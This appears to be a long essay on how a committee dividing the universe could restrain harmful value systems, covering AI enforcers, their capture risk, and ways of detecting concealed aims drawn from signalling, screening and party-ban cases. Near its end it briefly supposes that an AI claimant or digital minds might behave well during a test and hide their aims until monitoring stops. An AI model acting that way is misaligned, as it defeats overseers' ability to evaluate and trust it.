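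Advanced AI might make it possible to bar harmful conduct without excluding the value system, through the same unbreakable contracts that could support moral trade. Forethought expects that AI delegates could negotiate these contracts using very few resources compared with the gains. A contract with the punishment group might require that an AI control all the group's computers and refuse to run any mind that would suffer severely. Both sides would inspect the AI before the group's probes left. Easy negotiation would also let the committee write different restrictions for thousands of groups instead of one crude rule for all.

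The AI would have to travel with the settlers. If a group can defend its star system against a much richer attacker, as Forethought suggests, nobody could rely on invading later to enforce the ban. The AI would also have to repair itself, resist the settlers' attempts to alter it, and interpret the contract in circumstances its drafters never imagined.

The enforcer would also have to keep working for a very long time, which makes the example's 95% figure demanding. If an enforcer has a 0.1% chance of failing permanently each century, it has a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting a million. To prevent 95% of the harm on average over a million years, it would need a failure rate of roughly 0.001% per century, even if it worked perfectly until it failed.

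### Who restrains the enforcer?

An enforcer strong enough to stop any group from building a hell may also be strong enough to rob or enslave every group. Nozick says he doesn't discuss controls on his central authority because he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* considers this a gap, because his minimal state has no competitors to keep its prices down or its quality up. Only political or constitutional limits could restrain it, and he doesn't mention any.

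As a rough calculation, suppose harmful groups hold 10% of all resources and groups that would be vindicated hold the rest. Without an enforcer, the future is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6. With an enforcer and the effective ban on everyone, it is worth 0.72 − 0.015, or about +0.71. But if a harmful group captures the enforcer and takes everything, the future is worth −3. The enforcer is therefore worth having only if the chance of capture is below about 2.8%. If the ban does not reduce the value the vindicated groups produce, the limit rises to about 7.3%.

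The committee could reduce the risk by dividing the power. Suppose there are five enforcers, at least three must agree before any of them can act, and each has an independent 5% chance of becoming corrupt. The chance that three or more become corrupt is then about 0.12%. But if all five are copies of one AI, a flaw in the original may corrupt them all, and the chance goes back up to 5%. Kukathas's overlapping jurisdictions have an advantage because separate communities could build and run enforcers of different designs, but they would be slower to agree that a particular group was breaking the rules.

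It is also hard to decide whether anyone should be able to change the enforcer's instructions. If nobody can, a mistaken ban will last as long as the machines do, but if somebody can, a harmful group may gain control of whoever holds that power. Requiring several independent reviews before any change would help, but it would also give supporters of a mistaken ban several chances to block its repeal.

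### When the majority bans the best things

People might also use an honest and reliable enforcer to ban something valuable. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of Forethought's work, MacAskill warns that a majority might ban the very highest goods. As an analogy, he points out that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs. To a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good in itself, these are arguably the best goods anyone can buy.

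The analogy doesn't depend on whether the drug laws are right, though a hedonist might dispute the example because drugs can also damage people's health and cause misery. Legislators who want to prevent harm may not count the pleasure they forbid as a benefit. A future majority could similarly forbid minds that live in constant bliss because it found them disgusting or undignified. If such minds mattered most, this would be the case in which a ban preserves only 5% of the value. The group that wanted to create them would keep its galaxy, but would lose almost as much as if the committee had excluded the group.

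A vote protects a minority's aims no better than it protects the minority's share. In Nozick's Tale of the Slave, a master gradually hands his power over to his 10,000 slaves, who decide together what each of them may do. One slave has no vote at first, and later gets one that affects the result only if the others are exactly tied. Nozick asks when this man stopped being a slave.

A committee could limit the danger by banning only acts that have a victim. This would ban torturing a prisoner but not keeping a mind in constant bliss, since that mind doesn't seem to be anyone's victim. The test is better than disgust, but it doesn't settle every case. Forethought suggests that people could design digital minds that genuinely enjoy their servitude, and that creating them might still be bad. A ban that required the victim to complain would allow people to create these minds, but a ban on everything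 that might wrong a mind could forbid creating most minds.

The wording of a ban on suffering raises the same problem. If the committee forbids creating minds only when the purpose is to make them suffer, the punishment group can't build its hell, but a factory may still use suffering minds because they are cheap. A ban on creating any mind that will suffer would forbid having children. A ban on severe and lasting suffering, whatever its purpose, seems better than either. It would cover minds that don't exist yet, which Cederborg's veto over hostile wishes would not, and it would still allow lives with ordinary grief and effort.

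Even this ban would rule out the main good of the view that some people deserve endless pain, if that view were vindicated. The committee would have to accept that loss, since it can't both permit such punishment and prevent the harm. Most other value systems would lose very little, including those of people who defend digital minds, build shrines or collect galaxies.

### Putting distance between rival projects

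If a powerful enforcer is so dangerous, the committee might prefer to keep rival groups far apart and leave them alone. One proposal, a stratified utopia, would extend the bargain in which the majority takes the Milky Way and the total utilitarians take the other galaxies by dividing the universe into many shells around the Earth, with stranger and more ambitious aims further out.

The arrangement works best when groups want different things. Suppose one group values all nearby resources at 100 and all distant ones at 1, and a second group has the opposite preference. If they split both kinds equally, each gets 50.5. If the first takes everything nearby and the second takes everything distant, each gets 100. Neither has to persuade or control the other.

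Distance helps less when two groups want the same place, such as a holy site where each wants its own temple. It also fails if one group objects to another's conduct wherever it happens. Someone who thinks wild nature is full of terrible suffering will still object if it flourishes in another galaxy.

Distance also does not protect victims within a territory. It might save the heretics who live on Earth, because the punishment group would have trouble reaching them, but the group could create new heretics in its own star system. If nine-tenths of its victims would be created there, distance would prevent only a tenth of the harm, and the threshold would be 27%, the same as with exit.

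Separation can even make those victims worse off. Some versions of the proposal would block information from the outer shells so that people near the Earth could live undisturbed by what happens there, but those people would then hear nothing from prisoners in an outer shell. Distance also makes it harder to leave, since the nearest safe community may be many light-years away. If a prisoner a thousand light-years from the Earth sent a call for help, a rescuer from the Earth who responded to it would reach her at least two thousand years after she sent it.

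## What if a value system hides its aims to pass the test?

A group that expects to lose its share because of its aims can lie about them. The believers in eternal punishment could tell the committee that they no longer wanted a hell and now wanted only quiet galaxies full of monasteries. If the committee believed them, it would consider them no more dangerous than a randomly chosen adult.

### Why bigger shares invite more lying

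A group can expect to gain from lying when the lie's chance of success, multiplied by the value of the share, exceeds the burden of lying. Suppose that burden is 10, because members have to guard the secret, rewrite their sermons and pretend for years, and that the lie works 70% of the time. Lying isn't worthwhile for a share that the group values at 10, since 0.7 × 10 = 7, but it is for a share that the group values at 100, since 0.7 × 100 = 70. The burden probably grows much more slowly than the share, because the group needs only one false creed however large the share is.

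With these numbers, nobody would lie for a share worth less than about 14. The committee would therefore get more honest answers if little depended on each one, but when it is dividing the universe, the stakes are about as high as possible.

Harmless groups also have a reason to misreport their aims. The few hundred defenders of digital minds might present themselves as an ordinary charity if they thought their real view would alarm the committee. If the committee discovered the lie, it might conclude that they were hiding something terrible.

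### Terms that make groups reveal themselves

Economists have studied the same problem in hiring and insurance. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked how employers can recognise able workers when every applicant claims to be able. Employers can look for a costly signal, something able workers can acquire more cheaply than less able workers can.

In Spence's example, an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. A unit of education costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1, and teaches neither anything useful. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else, the less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so he doesn't study. The able worker spends only 0.75 for the same raise, so he does. Employers can then tell the two apart without relying on what either of them says.

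This works only because education costs the two workers different amounts. A long fast or an expensive ceremony would be a poor signal of harmless aims, since a fanatic would undergo it at least as willingly as anyone else. The signal must also cost more as the prize grows. If the able worker's raise were 100 instead of 1, employers would have to demand at least 100 units of education, which would cost him half of what he gained. If the prize were a galaxy, a small, poor group might not be able to afford a convincing signal.

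Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), considered what the side without information can do. An insurer that can't tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones can offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low price. High-risk customers pay for full cover because they expect to claim, while low-risk customers settle for partial cover. Economists call this screening. It succeeds when each type of customer prefers the terms meant for it, but it leaves low-risk customers with less cover than they would have bought at a fair price if the insurer could have recognised them.

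A committee could offer a similar menu. Each group would choose between a galaxy with an enforced ban on creating suffering minds and a payment on Earth that any group would value at 20. A harmless group might value an unrestricted galaxy at 100 and a restricted one at 80, so it would take the galaxy. A group that values creating a hell nine times as much as everything else it could do might also value an unrestricted galaxy at 100, but it would value a restricted one at 10, so it would take the payment.

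The menu fails if the harmful group thinks it can break the ban later. If the group puts the chance of this at *f*, it values the restricted galaxy at 10 + 90*f*, which is more than 20 when *f* is above 11%. The menu also fails if groups expect the committee to cancel the payment or to arrest everyone who chooses it. When the ban is sure to hold, the victims are safe whatever the group secretly wants. The committee most needs to know a group's aims when the ban is weak, and the menu is least likely to reveal them in that case.

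### What concealment does to a test

If the committee can't design such a menu, it has to investigate. Suppose 1,000 groups apply and 10% of them are harmful. The committee's test catches 90% of the harmful groups and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so it flags 90 harmful groups and 45 harmless ones. Two thirds of the flagged groups are harmful, and only 10 harmful groups pass.

Now suppose the harmful groups learn to conceal their aims, and the test catches only 30% of them. It flags 30 harmful groups and the same 45 others, while the remaining 70 harmful groups pass. Both passing and failing become less reliable signs of whether a group is harmful. Only 40% of the groups that fail are harmful, and 7.6% of the groups that pass are harmful, up from 1.2%.

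So far, the number of innocent groups that fail hasn't changed, but it grows if the committee responds by making the test stricter. If the scores of harmful and innocent groups follow bell curves with equal spreads, the committee would have to flag about 56% of the innocent groups, or 508, to catch 90% of the harmful ones again.

The table uses the same losses as before, 1 for a wrongful exclusion and 3 for a wrongful inclusion.

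| Test | Harmful groups that pass | Others excluded | Loss if all the others would be vindicated | Loss if a tenth of them would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Test without concealment | 10 | 45 | 75 | 35 |
| Same test with concealment | 70 | 45 | 255 | 215 |
| Stricter test with concealment | 10 | 508 | 538 | 81 |

If all the other groups would be vindicated, the stricter test is worse than no test. If only a tenth of them would be, and the rest are mistaken but harmless, the stricter test is much better than keeping the existing one. A committee that discovers widespread lying should therefore estimate how much good the groups it would wrongly exclude might do before it makes the test stricter.

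### Banning a party for what it might do

Democracies face this problem with political parties, which can promise to respect the constitution until they control the police. In 1930 Hitler swore in a Leipzig courtroom that the Nazis would seek power only by legal means, though he also said heads would roll once they had it. Karl Loewenstein, a German lawyer who fled the Nazis, argued in 1937 that fascists were using democratic freedoms to destroy democracy. He called for a "militant democracy" that would restrict such movements before they won, for example by banning private militias and subversive parties.

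Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved the Welfare Party, or Refah, in 1998. Refah had more seats in parliament than any other party and had led a coalition government for about a year. A 1997 poll projected that it might win 67% of the vote at the next general election, according to Quimbee's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) v. Turkey*. The judges thought Refah wanted to replace the secular state with one based on Islamic law, but its official programme didn't propose this.

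In *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights looked beyond the party's programme because, it noted, parties hostile to democracy had previously hidden their aims until they took power. The judges considered whether the leaders' speeches and acts together gave a clear picture of the society the party wanted, and whether the danger was close enough. Law and Pluralism's *Refah Partisi and Others v. Turkey* explains that the case against Refah rested on statements and positions of its chairman and some of its members. The judges also held that a state need not wait before it intervenes.

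Judges could reasonably disagree about this. Three of the seven judges who first heard the case dissented because they thought dissolution was disproportionate, according to ICNL's *Refah Partisi (The Welfare Party) and Others v. Turkey*. On appeal, all 17 judges of the Grand Chamber upheld the dissolution.

The Refah standard makes it harder for a party to hide its aims behind a mild programme. But politicians say many things they never do, so the standard can also lead judges to ban a party for speeches it wouldn't have acted on. Refah's year in office was some evidence of how it would govern, but it had coalition partners to restrain it. Since the party was banned, nobody can check whether the judges were right.

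The ban also made later statements harder to interpret. In 2001 former members of Refah helped found the Justice and Development Party, which called itself conservative rather than Islamist. It won the 2002 election. Its founders may have changed their minds, or they may have learned what a party could not say without being banned. A committee that excludes one group for its stated aims will have the same difficulty interpreting what the next applicant says.

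### A party too weak to ban

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set a more demanding standard in 2017, when it declined to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). Its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) describe a ban as a democratic state's sharpest weapon, but a double-edged one.

According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), a party's aims include whatever it intends to achieve, openly or covertly. As evidence, the judges generally treated the conduct of a party's leaders and the content of its publications as the party's own. They counted the conduct of ordinary members and supporters only if it expressed the party's political will, for instance because it reflected a basic tendency within the party.

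But the court can ban a party with anti-constitutional aims only if the party works systematically towards them and there are specific and weighty signs that it might succeed. The court did not yet require any prospect of success when it banned the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it found that the NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order and was working to do so, but had no realistic chance. The party had fewer than 6,000 members and a single seat in the European Parliament, and no other party in the federal or state parliaments would form a coalition with it.

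This standard protects a weak party from an unnecessary ban, but it risks letting the party grow until a ban becomes difficult. It would be a poor standard for dividing galaxies, because a group that is powerless today would have plenty of power once it received one. When the committee estimates how much harm a group could do, it has to include the power that the group's share would give it.

Schuldt argues in *Mixed Signals of Europeanization* that even the stricter German standard falls short of what European human rights law requires for a ban. He also examines a milder measure that German lawmakers introduced later in 2017, which lets the court cut off public funding for parties with anti-constitutional aims even if they have no prospect of success. In 2024 the court cut off funding for six years to the NPD, which had by then renamed itself Die Heimat, but the party could still stand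 for election.

### Suspicion without proof

The NPD was fairly open about its aims. Concealment matters more in the dispute over Alternative for Germany (AfD), a much larger far-right party that was polling at about 29% in 2026, according to Știrile ProTV's *Instanța din Bavaria a decis că AfD poate fi supravegheată*. In May 2025 Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as a confirmed extremist organisation. The classification permits closer surveillance and could help prepare a ban.

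After the AfD went to court, the administrative court in Cologne ordered Germany's domestic intelligence agency to stop classifying the party as confirmed extremist until the court has decided the main case (VG Köln, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*, 2026). The agency had argued that a deliberately cautious party programme proves nothing about a party's real aims. It also dismissed a 2021 declaration, in which the AfD rejected the accusations, as a legal tactic.

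The judges looked well beyond the programme. They considered speeches, interviews and social media posts, including statements that free-speech law protects, and they didn't demand absolute certainty. They found that the AfD's 2025 election programme discriminated against Muslims by demanding bans on building minarets and on headscarves in public institutions. They gave no weight to that programme's promise to respect religious freedom, because it left both demands in place.

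The judges also strongly suspected that the AfD was concealing some of its real aims for tactical reasons. But the agency had relied on public sources and had given the court no intelligence about secret plans, so the judges wouldn't assume that such plans existed. They didn't think that a larger number of hostile statements proved more than the earlier ones had. They concluded that some people in the party were working against the constitution, but not that this tendency dominated the party. The party's calls for "remigration" didn't change that conclusion because, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *First AfD victory* reports, the judges weren't sufficiently certain that the AfD planned to expel residents with a migration background indiscriminately.

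This approach protects people from being punished for secret plans that their opponents only imagine, but it also rewards hiding one's aims. The proposed minaret and headscarf bans counted against the AfD because it had published them, which a more careful party would not have done.

Investigators may need informants to discover aims that a party keeps out of print, but then have to withdraw them before they can prove those aims in court. Theil (2017) explains in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* that the first attempt to ban the NPD failed chiefly because informants held senior positions in the party. If the state is paying some of a party's leaders, a court can't easily tell whose aims their statements express. The Constitutional Court agreed to hear the second case only because it was satisfied that the authorities had deactivated all their informants in the party's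 leadership.

It may be more useful to look at whom a party tolerates. news.at's *Gutachten* describes a legal report on the AfD by the German Society for Civil Rights. The AfD keeps a list of extremist groups whose members may not join it, but according to the report, its leaders cooperate with such groups. It also expels members fairly often, though not the ones who stand out for anti-constitutional views. A committee could examine a group's internal discipline in the same way. If the punishment group claimed it no longer wanted a hell, it should be able to name preachers it had dismissed for demanding one.

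German authorities and courts have reached different conclusions about different parts of the AfD. Five of the sixteen states classify their branches of the party as confirmed extremist. In June 2026 a court in Hanover declined to block a stricter classification of the Lower Saxony branch, according to Niedersächsisches Innenministerium (2026). The Cologne court plans to start hearing the main case on 10 March 2027, and dpa-AFX's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026) notes that appeals could follow.

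Waiting for proof is risky because the party may gain power in the meantime. dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) describes a meeting of interior ministers in December 2026, days before an AfD politician was due to stand for election as premier of Saxony-Anhalt. Many Social Democrats wanted to prepare a case for a ban, while most Christian Democrats preferred to defeat the party politically or to wait for the Cologne court. Only the two houses of parliament and the federal government can apply for a ban, so the AfD's competitors largely decide whether to apply.

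| Case | What the judges required | Result | Mistake they risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party, 1956 | Anti-constitutional aims and active opposition, but no prospect of success | Ban | Banning a party that could do little harm |
| Refah, 2003 | A clear picture from speeches and acts, and a danger close enough to justify action | Dissolution upheld | Banning a party that would have governed lawfully |
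| NPD, 2017 | Aims, systematic action and some prospect of success | No ban | Sparing a party that later grows |
| AfD, 2026 | Sufficient certainty that hostile aims dominate the whole party | Classification suspended | Sparing a party that hides its aims |

### Oaths that catch the honest

Governments have often tried the simpler method of making people swear that they don't hold the forbidden view. England's Test Act of 1673 required public officials to take communion in the Church of England and reject a central Catholic doctrine. Devout Catholics gave up their posts, including the king's brother. Some Protestants outside the Church took communion once to qualify and then went back to their own chapels.

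In 1787, Oliver Ellsworth, who helped draft the United States Constitution, defended its ban on religious tests. He argued that unprincipled people would comply outwardly, so a test could keep out only honest people.

The University of California repeated the mistake in 1950, when it dismissed 31 academics who refused to sign an anti-communist oath. Nobody had accused them of being communists. One of them, the historian Ernst Kantorowicz, had fought communists in Germany after the First World War. A communist willing to lie could have signed and kept his job.

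Refusing an oath can even be evidence that someone is less likely to be harmful. If 100 of a government's 1,000 staff are harmful, and 2% of the harmful staff refuse an oath compared with 5% of the others, then 2 harmful people and 45 others refuse. Only about 4% of those who refuse are harmful, so dismissing them all slightly raises the proportion of harmful people among the remaining staff.

Refusing an oath is better evidence of harmful aims if the oath requires people to renounce something only harmful people care about. Few harmless groups would object to promising never to torture anyone. But the oath would exclude only the members of the punishment group who were too devout to deny their faith, and those willing to lie would get the galaxy.

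Severe penalties don't solve this problem. From the seventeenth century, Japanese officials made suspected Christians step on an image of Christ or Mary, and punished those who refused, in some cases with death. Other Christians stepped on the image, and their communities practised in secret for more than two centuries, until missionaries returned in the 1860s and many members came forward. These Christians were harmless, but their history suggests that a group with worse aims could also hide its aims for generations.

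Governments can also investigate people instead of relying on their word. In July 2025 the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate introduced reliability checks for people who work for members of its parliament and party groups, and barred public funding for those it considers hostile to the constitution. The state's constitutional court refused the AfD's request to suspend the rules, according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Eilantrag der AfD-Fraktion auf Außervollzugsetzung der Zuverlässigkeitsüberprüfung* (2026). A check can catch someone who would sign an oath insincerely, but only if he has left evidence of his beliefs.

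### Words, records and later compliance

A committee can judge a group by its stated aims, its past conduct, or how it behaves after it receives a share. Stated aims are strong evidence when they count against the group. If a group says it wants to build a hell, the committee should usually believe it, because few people would invent an aim that could lose them a galaxy. A denial is much weaker evidence, since harmful and harmless groups would both make it.

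Past conduct is harder to fake, especially conduct from before anyone knew that a committee would be judging it. A group that ran prisons decently a century ago wasn't trying to impress the committee. But most groups have never had enough power to show what they would do with it, and new ones have no record at all. An old record can also make a group look worse than it is now. Many churches that once burned heretics now run hospitals, and it would be absurd to judge them mainly by the burnings.

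If a group follows the rules after admission, potential victims are protected even if the group is insincere. Monitoring compliance also gives the committee a second chance to catch groups that lied. Of the 925 groups that passed the test despite concealment, 70 were harmful. If half of the harmful groups break the rules during a trial period, and the committee wrongly accuses 1% of the harmless ones, it removes 35 harmful groups and about 9 harmless ones. The proportion of remaining groups that are harmful falls from 7.6% to 4%.

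The harmful groups that remain are likely to be the most patient. A group that expects to keep a galaxy for a million years gives up only 0.01% of that time by behaving well for a century. Similarly, an AI claimant's behaviour during the test may not show how it will behave afterwards.

A long trial might change a group that is only pretending. Its children would grow up hearing the public creed, and their parents would have to decide when to tell them the secret. Some of the children might then reject it or reveal it. A long trial would help much less with digital people who never age and don't need to raise successors. They could keep the secret for as long as the committee kept watching, and a fixed end date would only tell them how long they had to wait.
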